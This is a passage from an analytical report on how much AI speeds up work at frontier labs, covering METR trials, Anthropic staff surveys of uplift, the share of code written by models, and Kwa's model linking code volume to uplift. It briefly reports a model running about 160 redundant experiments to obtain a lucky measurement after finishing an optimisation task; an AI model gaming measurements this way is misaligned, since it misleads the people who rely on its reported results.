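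Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers would start an agent on one task and work on another while it ran. A developer who records the whole period for both tasks counts that time twice, which makes work with AI look slower than it was. To avoid this, she would have to track the minutes she spent on each task as she switched between them.

Developers' choice of tasks could bias the results the other way. Some said that with agents they took on different kinds of work, chosen to suit what AI does well. An agent might finish in an hour a job that would have taken a person a day, but if nobody would have spent a day on it, the benefit is smaller than the seven hours the comparison suggests. Developers also reported differences in quality, such as how many tests they wrote, which could bias the results in either direction.

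METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers, but that the bias is limited because selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks. If the new developers withheld a quarter of their work, measured by how long it would take without AI, and AI would have halved the time for that quarter, the overall saving would be about 16% instead of 4%, an uplift of about 1.2. Even if AI had finished the withheld work instantly, the uplift would be only about 1.4, because the rest of the work would still take almost as long as before (Amdahl's law). To reach the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff later estimated for themselves, the developers would have had to withhold about three quarters of their work, even with AI finishing it instantly. These calculations don't cover people who refused to take part, who could have gained far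 more.

All of this assumes that developers withheld the tasks where AI saves the most time. They choose what to withhold by what they expect, and in the first trial they greatly overestimated how much time AI would save. They may also avoid working without AI because it is tiring, even when it isn't slower. After the first trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort. Still, those developers could tell which tasks AI would help with most, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias. The size of the bias is less certain. One developer in the follow-up described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, but estimates like that need to be checked against measured times.

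Each of METR's ideas for a better trial has a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop people from choosing what to submit, but the work would be less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce selective submission of tasks, but even more people would refuse to join, and the comparison would be less precise. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to follow the rules. METR has also tried to estimate time savings from transcripts of agent sessions, which doesn't require a comparison group working without AI.

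### What other trials have found

Company trials before 2025 mostly found that AI helped. In a 2023 experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, programmers who had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, built a simple web server about 56% faster. Field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company covered 4,867 developers. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that, across these experiments combined, developers completed 26% more tasks with AI, with the largest gains among less experienced developers.

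These results are dated because the models were weaker than GPT-4. They also contradict METR's first trial less sharply than they appear to. A simple web server is a self-contained exercise that resembles a lot of the code in a model's training data. The field experiments counted pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) as "tasks", and developers can split the same work into more of them. The larger gains for novices also fit METR's finding that AI helps least where people know the code best.

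Newer experiments on small tasks give mixed results. In a study of 151 participants, almost all professional developers, Borg (2025) found that an AI assistant cut the median time to add a feature to a web application by 31%. When other developers later extended the AI-assisted code without AI, they were not significantly faster or slower than with code written without it. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a trial with 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used it for explanations rather than to do the work. The developers with AI took 23 minutes and the others 25, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Some of those with AI spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to the assistant.

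*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for a control group without AI by comparing two kinds of AI help. It asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half worked with an agent that edited their code, and the rest with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but understood their own code less well. When everyone then had to extend the program with only the chatbot, the agent group did not do much better. Because every student had AI, the study can't measure uplift over working without it.

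The results are hard to combine because the studies use so many designs and measures. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes in the literature, with a typical study using about five. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for all settings.

The trial that comes closest to measuring research progress was in social science. In *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited researchers who did not yet use coding agents and gave a random 400 of them two months of access to Claude Code. Over six months, those 400 started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

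Writing and revising may have been the bottleneck. It could also be too early to tell, since many papers take longer than six months. The two groups also differed little in their AI use, because the control group could use AI too. Of those with free access, 42% used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the others. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering researchers an agent, not the effect of relying on one.

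Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted agents on their own and found that they produced more research than those who had not. The trial gives reason to doubt that agents caused the difference. Productive people may adopt new tools sooner, so any comparison between a lab's heaviest AI users and everyone else calls for caution.

### What the trials can say about frontier labs

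The 19% slowdown is weak evidence of how fast frontier labs work today, because developers in the trial used early-2025 models and lab staff now use much stronger ones. METR itself writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that newer models appear to speed developers up materially.

Like METR's developers, many lab staff are experts who work in large codebases that they know well and that rely on a good deal of unwritten knowledge. But much research code is written for one experiment and never maintained, so missing documentation hardly matters. Such code is closer to the small new projects where METR expected AI to help. Lab staff also use agents every day and can build tools around them, while most of the developers in the first trial were new to Cursor. Most of these differences suggest a larger uplift inside the labs, though we can't tell from any of the trials how much larger.

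The trial's tasks also differ from research work inside the labs. No task in METR's first trial was meant to take more than about two hours, and none required a developer to wait days for a training run or decide which idea should get the chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that as AI does more of the research, people may spend more of their time checking that experiments were designed and run correctly. Time spent checking was one of the things that offset the time AI saved in the 2025 trial. A trial with fixed tasks also leaves out the extra code and experiments that people take on only because agents make them easy.

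Even a perfect trial of this type would measure uplift, not the progress multiplier. If the returning developers' uplift of 1.22 applied to all research labour in a lab, research output would rise by only about 10%, assuming equal weights for labour and compute and an elasticity of 1. Code review can absorb part of the gain before it reaches research output, both at Anthropic and elsewhere. Chen and Stratton (2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*) found in data from 718 firms that coding agents raised coding productivity, but that longer reviews and more revisions kept the gains from fully showing up in software output. Their study was not a randomised trial, but it followed the work further than METR's could.

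A lab could run its own trial using data on experiments and results that METR lacked. But METR's problem would be worse there, since lab staff depend on agents more than the open-source developers did, and working without them would set back the lab's research. A less disruptive design would follow Balepur and colleagues by giving some teams the newest agent and others last year's. This would show whether better models still make researchers faster, which matters more for a feedback loop than the total uplift, though it would not measure that total.

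The 2025 finding that remains most relevant is the gap between how much developers thought AI sped them up and its measured effect, because much of the evidence from inside the labs consists of staff estimating their own uplift. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5, their estimated uplift of 4 would really be about 2.7. But there is no particular reason to expect the same factor. People who have used agents daily for a year may judge the effect better than developers who had just started, but they also have less recent experience of working without agents.

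## Researchers' own estimates of their speedup

Most of what outsiders know about how much AI speeds up work inside the frontier labs comes from asking the staff, and most of the published surveys are Anthropic's. The typical estimate rose from about 1.5x in August 2025 to about 4x in March 2026. The models improved over those months, but Anthropic also changed whom it surveyed and what it asked.

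### Anthropic's surveys up to February 2026

In August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were its best models, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic 2025). They reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive because of it. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain. About one in seven thought Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

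Anthropic also asked how Claude had changed the time people spent on each kind of task and how much they produced. On average, time fell slightly and output rose by more. An engineer might spend nearly as many hours debugging but fix far more bugs. Some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up or understand its code. Others took longer because they persisted with problems they would once have abandoned, which would look like a slowdown to anyone who measured only time.

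Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, such as dashboards, documentation and exploratory work that was not worth doing by hand. Since they used Claude for 59% of their work, this amounts to roughly 16% of all their work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, because they usually had to steer Claude and check the result.

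Anthropic has since put similar questions to staff for its system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that labs publish with new models. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it recruited 18 people, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work before estimating their gain. The median estimate was a 100% gain, or 2x, but a few very high answers pulled the mean up to 220%, or 3.2x. Most would rather have lost the new model than Claude Code, so they seem to have valued the tools around the model more than its latest upgrade.

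In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 people, deliberately including infrastructure and maintenance staff, to estimate their uplift from Claude Opus 4.6. The estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8, with a mean of 2.5 and a median of 2. The median was the same as for the older model, but this group had fewer enthusiasts, so we can't tell whether uplift had stalled or the change in respondents hid a rise.

### The March 2026 poll

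The estimate of 4 is the approximate median from a poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, which staff could use before its release, with what they would have produced without any AI models. Anthropic told them to consider only the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a geometric mean of about 4 as well, and notes that the answers varied widely. A geometric mean averages ratios, so answers of 2 and 8 average to 4 instead of 5. A few enormous answers therefore can't explain the result.

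The estimated gain is relative to using no AI at all, so part of it comes from what AI could already do before Mythos Preview. Taken at face value, the medians for the two models imply that moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview doubled people's output, but the two surveys had different respondents and probably different wording.

Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than respondents estimated. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the biases or the finer points of the question, and METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate their gains. Anthropic still finds the overall claim plausible because it fits the growth in merged code and the company's observation that many staff do their core work several times faster.

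These observations give the estimates some support, but they aren't independent checks. Code counts also rise when people take on extra work because it now takes less effort, and a manager who watches a colleague work with an agent has to imagine, just as the colleague does, how the work would have gone without it. Anthropic also doesn't treat the figure of 4 as a progress multiplier, and puts that multiplier below 2.

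### METR's survey of speed and value

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. It found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its own contacts. METR suspected that people asked about productivity tend to think about speed, even when the question is meant to measure how much more they contribute, so it asked about speed and contribution separately.

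The speed question concerned how much longer the respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. For value, METR told them to consider what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable" and asked three versions of the question:

- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
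- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median for speed was 3, and the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the version. METR designed the questions about months and fractions to give matching answers, since someone who would have needed two months should also say they would have produced half as much in one. The answers differed noticeably. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because splitting work among several people wastes some of their effort, but found no clear sign of this.

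With one of these wordings, respondents put their value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 2026 figure matches the median Anthropic's staff gave for Opus 4.6 a month earlier, even though most of METR's respondents came from outside Anthropic.

| When | Respondents | What they estimated | Typical uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic staff | Productivity gain from Claude | 1.5 |
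| November 2025 | 18 Anthropic staff, mostly heavy users | Productivity gain with Opus 4.5 | 2 |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff in mixed roles | Productivity gain with Opus 4.6 | 2 |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | Output with Mythos Preview, on projects they would have done anyway | 4 |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of work with AI tools | 1.4 to 2 |
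| February to April 2026 | The same 349 workers | Speed with AI tools | 3 |

Anthropic's staff had a stronger model than METR's respondents, did different work and answered a different question. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, so the gap between 4 and 2 doesn't by itself show that Anthropic's staff exaggerate or that they are far ahead of everyone else. In a later note on measuring agents, METR cites both figures and advises a great deal of caution with each.

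### How the wording changes the answer

A hypothetical researcher works 40 hours a week and, without AI, would spend all of them on her main project. AI makes that work twice as fast. It also lets her build, in a day, a set of dashboards and small tools that would have taken 96 hours by hand. These are only as useful as 24 hours of her old work on the main project, so she would never have built them without AI.

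| | Hours spent with AI | Hours the work would take without AI | Value, in hours of unaided project work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main project | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Dashboards and tools | 8 | 96 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 88 |

She could honestly give three different figures, depending on the question. She does a fixed piece of her main project twice as fast. She gets 4 times as much done (160/40), measured by how long the work would have taken her unaided. Her week is 2.2 times as valuable (88/40). The dashboards and tools account for the whole difference between the last two figures.

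To avoid this problem, the March poll asked only about projects that people would have worked on anyway. A researcher who followed the instruction would leave out the dashboards and answer 2. But the instruction is hard to apply within a project. If she runs five extra checks on an experiment because they now take little effort, those checks are part of a project she would have done anyway, but she would not have run them by hand. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, including the ones they took on because of AI, and therefore overestimate their speedup.

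One of Anthropic's own examples shows how large the distortion can be. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, which is a 48-fold uplift if counted as one month's output. The fixes may have been very useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not otherwise have happened, so nobody had previously thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

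The gain in value can also exceed the gain in speed, for instance when AI lets a researcher attempt something important that she couldn't do before. METR expects speed to exceed value more often, and was surprised that the gap between them in its survey wasn't larger. Perhaps people take on less low-value work than METR assumed. They may also have answered the value questions with speed in mind, which would make even the lower figures too high.

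Value is the closest of the three quantities to a researcher's contribution to AI progress. It is also the hardest to judge, because few people could quantify the value of their last month's work, even though most have some idea of how long a task takes.

### Reasons to doubt the answers

People are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had helped them when it had slowed them down. Anthropic replied in its 2025 report that the conditions behind the slowdown, such as large codebases and unwritten knowledge, are typical of the tasks its staff avoid giving to Claude. Its staff may plausibly have learned what to delegate, but METR's developers could also choose when to use AI, and they still took longer.

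To estimate their speedup, researchers increasingly have to imagine working without AI. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Such a person has to remember how fast they used to be and guess how fast they would be now on harder projects. Estimates made in hindsight aren't obviously more accurate. METR's survey respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, which is close to what developers in METR's trial believed at around that time (1.25) and well above what METR measured (0.84). The survey covered different people doing different work, so their memory may be accurate, but the survey can't confirm this.

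The people who answer these surveys may also be unrepresentative. For its 2025 survey, Anthropic messaged 207 people directly, of whom 64 replied, and got another 68 responses from open invitations on Slack. It acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part. METR's problem was worse, since only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. In its survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains. If heavy users were also more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about AI, the medians are too high for technical workers as a whole.

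Anthropic's staff also have reasons to think well of Claude, since they build it and their company sells it. Their answers in 2025 were not anonymous, and Anthropic warns that staff may have inflated them. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in METR's survey. METR leans towards thinking that they had learned from its earlier results and were closer to the truth. But they may have overcorrected, and they have a stake too, because METR's best-known finding is that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

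METR examined the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. It could see the public results of two people's work and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It found the estimates of another two hard to believe, given what agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two. This review is a reason to doubt the extreme estimates, but it is little help in judging the typical ones.

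METR removed only 10 of 359 responses for suspicious patterns, and the remaining answers were fairly consistent. But consistency is limited evidence of accuracy, because people can be wrong by the same factor in every answer.

Asking what people would sacrifice for AI avoids some of these problems. The median respondent said they would give up the equivalent of 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, because Claude had estimated the salaries and because employers, rather than employees, receive most of the benefit of faster work. It suggests a stricter version in which some respondents actually lose access for a month. It also recommends that labs survey managers or productivity researchers, who may be able to judge staff's contributions better than the staff themselves can.

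### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic also asks staff whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It uses the answers to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold in its safety policy that would require extra safeguards. None of the 18 people who tested Opus 4.5 thought it had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats.

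For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that runs a model as an agent). Eleven of the 16 respondents said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Some of the five who gave the latter two answers had contradicted them elsewhere, for example by doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five, concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model qualified.

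The follow-up may have biased the result, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied high capability, and one of them never directly gave a new answer. Anthropic also told respondents, in the survey's title and opening line, that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, which METR thinks may have nudged them towards ruling it out. The lowest option, "unlikely", covered anything below 50%, so someone who saw a 1% chance would have given the same answer as someone who saw a 45% chance. METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the model could not automate research.

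Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Summaries often overstate the second result as "4 of 18 said yes". Anthropic did not follow up with the respondents this time, and it suspects that the numbers would have fallen if it had.

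In the published results, the number of staff who saw the model as a replacement rose from 0 of 16 for Opus 4.6 to as many as 5 of 18 for Mythos Preview. That rise may not be real, because the count for Opus 4.6 was 5 of 16 before the follow-up. Judging by their first answers, staff were no more likely to see the stronger model as a replacement, even though the median estimate of uplift had doubled. The groups are too small for either comparison to be reliable, but a model can make people much faster without coming any closer to doing their whole job.

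Bottlenecks are much harder to overlook with this question than with a multiplier. A fourfold uplift might come almost entirely from coding, but a replacement would also have to do the parts of the job that agents do badly. Staff who tried Mythos Preview listed those parts: managing itself through an ambiguous week, understanding the company's priorities, research taste, and checking its own work. Anthropic describes one case in which the model finished optimising some code, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating the same code to get a lucky measurement. More detailed questions can show more precisely where these limits are. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, describes an extended survey about Mythos Preview in which staff were almost evenly split on whether it would manage ambiguous week-long tasks, but were more optimistic about week-long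 tasks with a clear scope.

Respondents can also compare the model with junior colleagues they know, instead of having to imagine working without AI. A forecast about the next three months can be checked later, unlike an estimate of what a researcher would have produced last month without AI.

However, "no" covers a very wide range of situations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, still places it "well below" the company's human engineers at automated AI research, but that is little evidence of how much faster those engineers work when they use it. Anthropic considers a dramatic acceleration unlikely unless models can substitute for many senior researchers or have extreme abilities in some crucial area. METR disagrees that replacement has to come first, because AI could take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still set the direction. If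 setting the direction originally took a tenth of researchers' time, then by Amdahl's law they could become up to ten times as productive, ignoring limits on compute, without AI replacing any of them.

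## The share of code written by models

A company can count merged code from its records, without asking staff to estimate how they would work without AI. As of May 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the lines it merged into production to Claude. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

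At Google, AI generated about 75% of new code in April 2026, up from half in late 2025 and a quarter in October 2024. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that engineers review this code. The 75% figure covers the whole company, including the many teams that do no AI research. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI completed 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September.

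OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put AI's share of the company's code at roughly 80% in spring 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) also quotes him as saying that it is hard to know how much AI is not writing, so the 80% may be more of an impression than a count. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a weaker claim, that "Codex users" wrote almost all of the company's new code (techyes, *Sam Altman*). Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and someone who gives it one task a week counts as a user, so the claim doesn't show how much of the code Codex itself wrote.

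Anthropic counts lines and DeepMind counts changes, which can give very different results. Suppose an engineer fixes nine bugs by hand, each with a ten-line change, and an agent adds a 910-line tool in a single change. The agent has written 91% of the lines but made only 10% of the changes. When most AI help came from autocomplete, a company could measure what share of the characters programmers entered came from accepted suggestions. That works badly for agents, because the engineer may type only instructions.

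### Telling who wrote the code

Some agents submit code changes from their own accounts, and others add a note naming themselves as an author. Outsiders can search public code for both. Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex*, a page in an index of coding agents, attributed 5.1 million pull requests to Codex by June 2026. Amplifying treats counts from an agent's own account as exact, but warns that counts based on notes can vary by 30% to 40% between measurements. Both kinds of count are minimums, because they miss code that people copied from a chatbot and code whose note they deleted.

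The undercount may be large. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories at 224 organisations that work on AI and found traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests by the end of the study. The same search found none in early 2024, so false positives are probably rare, but this doesn't show how much AI-written code the search missed. Undercounting may not explain the whole gap between 17% and the labs' figures, because the study covered different organisations and measured pull requests rather than lines of code.

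A company can measure this share more accurately by logging what its agents write and matching it to the lines it merges. Anthropic says its attribution still has gaps, and that the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code that no person wrote. If Claude's measured share were 82% and half of the remaining 18% were auto-generated, Claude would have written about 90% of the lines that came from either Claude or a person (82 of every 91).

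Attribution can also give AI too much credit. A note that credits AI with a code change covers the whole change, including lines that a person wrote or corrected. An agent that renames a variable throughout a codebase may change thousands of lines without adding anything new.

Researchers who lack logs can train a classifier to recognise AI-written code, though it will sometimes mistake human code for AI code and vice versa. One such study covered more than 30 million Python contributions and estimated that AI helped write about a third of new functions in the US by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Surveys are simpler but vaguer. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes one by the software company Sonar, in which respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly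 assisted" 42% of their code in 2025.

### How Amodei's forecast turned out

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. After six months, he said the 90% prediction had come true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this, putting the average share of merged lines at about 50%, though a minority of teams were well above that. The share was probably closer to 90% if one counted any code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once.

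| What counts as "code" | 90% by September 2025? | Essentially all by March 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines at Anthropic | No, about 50% | No, still only "more than 80%" in May |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Roughly | Nearly, if the leaders' 90% or more is right |
| New code at Google | No, about 50% | No, 75% in April |
| Code across the industry | No, about 42% by developers' own estimates | No comparable figure |

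Amodei's forecast was wrong if it was about ordinary software, which is how most people would read it. It was roughly right only for one company, and only under a generous definition of code. But he was much more accurate about the direction than the date, since Claude's share of Anthropic's merged lines rose from almost nothing to over 80% in about fifteen months.

### Why a high share says little about speed

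Agents could write 95% of the code at two labs and speed up only one of them. In the lab that doesn't speed up, engineers might spend as long instructing and correcting the agents as they used to spend typing, so they finish no more work than before. In the other, they might finish ten times as much.

The share also cannot exceed 100%. By the end of 2025 Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, so the share had little room left to rise. Each contributor was then merging about 2.5 times as much code as before coding agents, and that amount more than tripled over the next six months.

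The share also doesn't reflect how much help the model needed. At DeepMind, only 11.9% of pull requests were "fully autonomous", meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Huxiu concludes that people still had to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite important parts in the other 88.1%. Someone who explains a change five times before the agent gets it right may have saved very little effort, but the change still counts as the agent's.

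Programmers have also relied on generated code for decades. Compilers produce nearly all of the machine code that computers run, and other tools turn short descriptions into long configuration files. These tools made programmers faster, but the share of code they produce is a poor measure of how much faster.

Companies can also raise the share directly. Google has tied the use of AI to performance reviews in some cases, according to TechSpot, which gives staff a reason to use it even where it doesn't help. By October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought the percentage was no longer relevant. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Google now tracks productivity and quality instead.

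### Eight times as much code

The volume of code, unlike the share written by models, has no upper limit. Anthropic's engineers merged a steady number of lines per day from 2021 to 2024. The number began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", but says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines.

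The figure is an average, and the "typical engineer" may be well below it. Anthropic divides all merged lines by the number of people who contributed code in the past twelve months, so a few people running many agents could account for much of the rise.

The increase is smaller when output is measured in pull requests instead of lines of code. gu-log's *Anthropic's Internal Data* (2026) quotes the company saying that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% as staff adopted Claude Code. If that increase dates from about the end of 2025, when lines were at 2.5 times their old level, the average pull request was about 50% longer than before.

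If each engineer now merges eight times as much code as before and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times everything an engineer used to merge. Engineers who mostly direct agents are unlikely to be writing more by hand than they did in 2024, so much of that 20% is probably auto-generated code, or Claude's code that Anthropic failed to attribute.

### Kwa's argument that uplift exceeds 2

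Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code still implies that agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. The simplest version of his model, which treats code and her other work as separate inputs, is:

Y = C^b × N^(1−b)

Y is her research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and b is the share of her time that coding took before AI. This is the earlier production function with an elasticity of 1, applied to one person's job instead of a whole lab. Kwa sets b at one half and assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. In this model she goes on splitting her time equally, so N stays the same. When the amount of code grows M times, her uplift is:

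U = M^b = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

An obvious objection is that extra code may be nearly useless without more of the other work. Kwa therefore lets the elasticity σ between code and other work vary. If g is how much faster she codes per hour, and she always divides her time in the best way, then:

U = (b × g^(σ−1) + 1 − b)^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M fixed at 8, each elasticity gives one value for g and one for the uplift.

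| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

The uplift barely changes with the elasticity because two effects nearly cancel out. When the elasticity is low, she spends less time coding and more on other work, so she must code extremely fast to merge eight times as much code. When it is high, she codes almost all day, so a smaller speedup explains the same volume. The close match is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when output has grown about 7.4 times (e²), which is near the eightfold growth here.

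Kwa then assumes that AI helps less with high-stakes code, such as changes to a large training run, than with a script that draws a chart. This lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, and his central estimate is about 2.5. He notes that others at METR disagree.

### Testing the assumptions

The argument is sensitive to the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If coding took a third of their time or less, the simple model gives an uplift of at most 2, since the cube root of 8 is 2. A share that low seems possible for research scientists who mostly choose and design experiments.

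Kwa's conclusion also depends on a new line of code being worth about as much as an old one. With b at one half, an uplift above 2 requires more than four times as much code of the old quality, so with an eightfold increase in code, the conclusion fails if the average line is worth less than half of what it was. Models do write wordier code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' finished pull requests were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing by 1.83, Kwa's rough central estimate of this ratio, would shrink the eightfold increase to 4.4, and his model with two kinds of code would then give an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

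Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Claude was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, so switching to a wordier author can't account for much of the later rise to 8 times. This is a good point, but as Kwa acknowledges, code could also become more bloated as people stop reading it. Quality may have improved at the same time. Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though they didn't all agree.

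Concise code can also have little value. METR staff have used agents to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa argues that such work has a minimum value. If an agent makes someone 25 times faster at it, and she chooses it over writing ordinary code by hand, each unit of it should be worth at least 1/25 as much as ordinary code. But that minimum is very low, and it assumes that people spend their time sensibly, though Kwa says that writing code with agents is often more fun than it used to be.

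Kwa's colleague Nate Rush gives these problems more weight. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is about 2.5 times, which means an uplift of only 1.6 in the simple model. Rush also thinks Kwa gives too little weight to which people the average covers. Anthropic sells software as well as doing research, and if product teams wrote most of the additional code, researchers may have gained much less than the average suggests.

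Assuming that AI helps only with coding makes the estimate too low. If AI made the other work even 1.3 times faster, the simple model would give 3.2. The coding speedups in the table also look attainable, at least for elasticities around 1 or above. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found that seven of its technical staff saved time by a factor of about 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with Claude Code in January 2026. METR says the method gives an upper bound, but Anthropic's staff had stronger models by the second quarter.

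An uplift above 2 is therefore plausible, but the volume of code can't establish it. The main unknown is the value of the average new line. Anthropic could investigate this, for example, by having a model remove every unnecessary line from samples of old human code and new Claude code, then comparing how much each sample shrinks. Someone would still have to judge whether the remaining code was useful.

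Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates. Measuring hours instead of the amount of code should correct for some wordiness in the code, but it still counts all the hours needed to build a tool that nobody needs.

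To convert uplift into a progress multiplier, Kwa follows the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in giving labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, with an elasticity of 1. Under these assumptions, an uplift of 2.8 would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, and Rush's figures would give about 1.3 times. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's view that its multiplier is below 2.

### From more code to more finished software

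*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted AI tools, comparing each with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete and two kinds of agent together raised developers' commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

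The results for agents that work alongside a developer, such as Claude Code, closely resemble Anthropic's numbers. Lines of code rose by 741%, to 8.4 times the starting level, and pull requests rose by 65%, but releases rose by only 20%. A large increase in code can therefore come with a much smaller increase in finished products.

To explain this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. Kwa's model would still give an uplift of about 2.5 at that elasticity, but researchers would have to code about 270 times faster per hour and spend only 1.5% of their time coding, which is hard to believe. Kwa rejects elasticities below 0.5 for this reason. One could equally conclude that much of the additional code is less valuable than the model assumes.

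Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't risen. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

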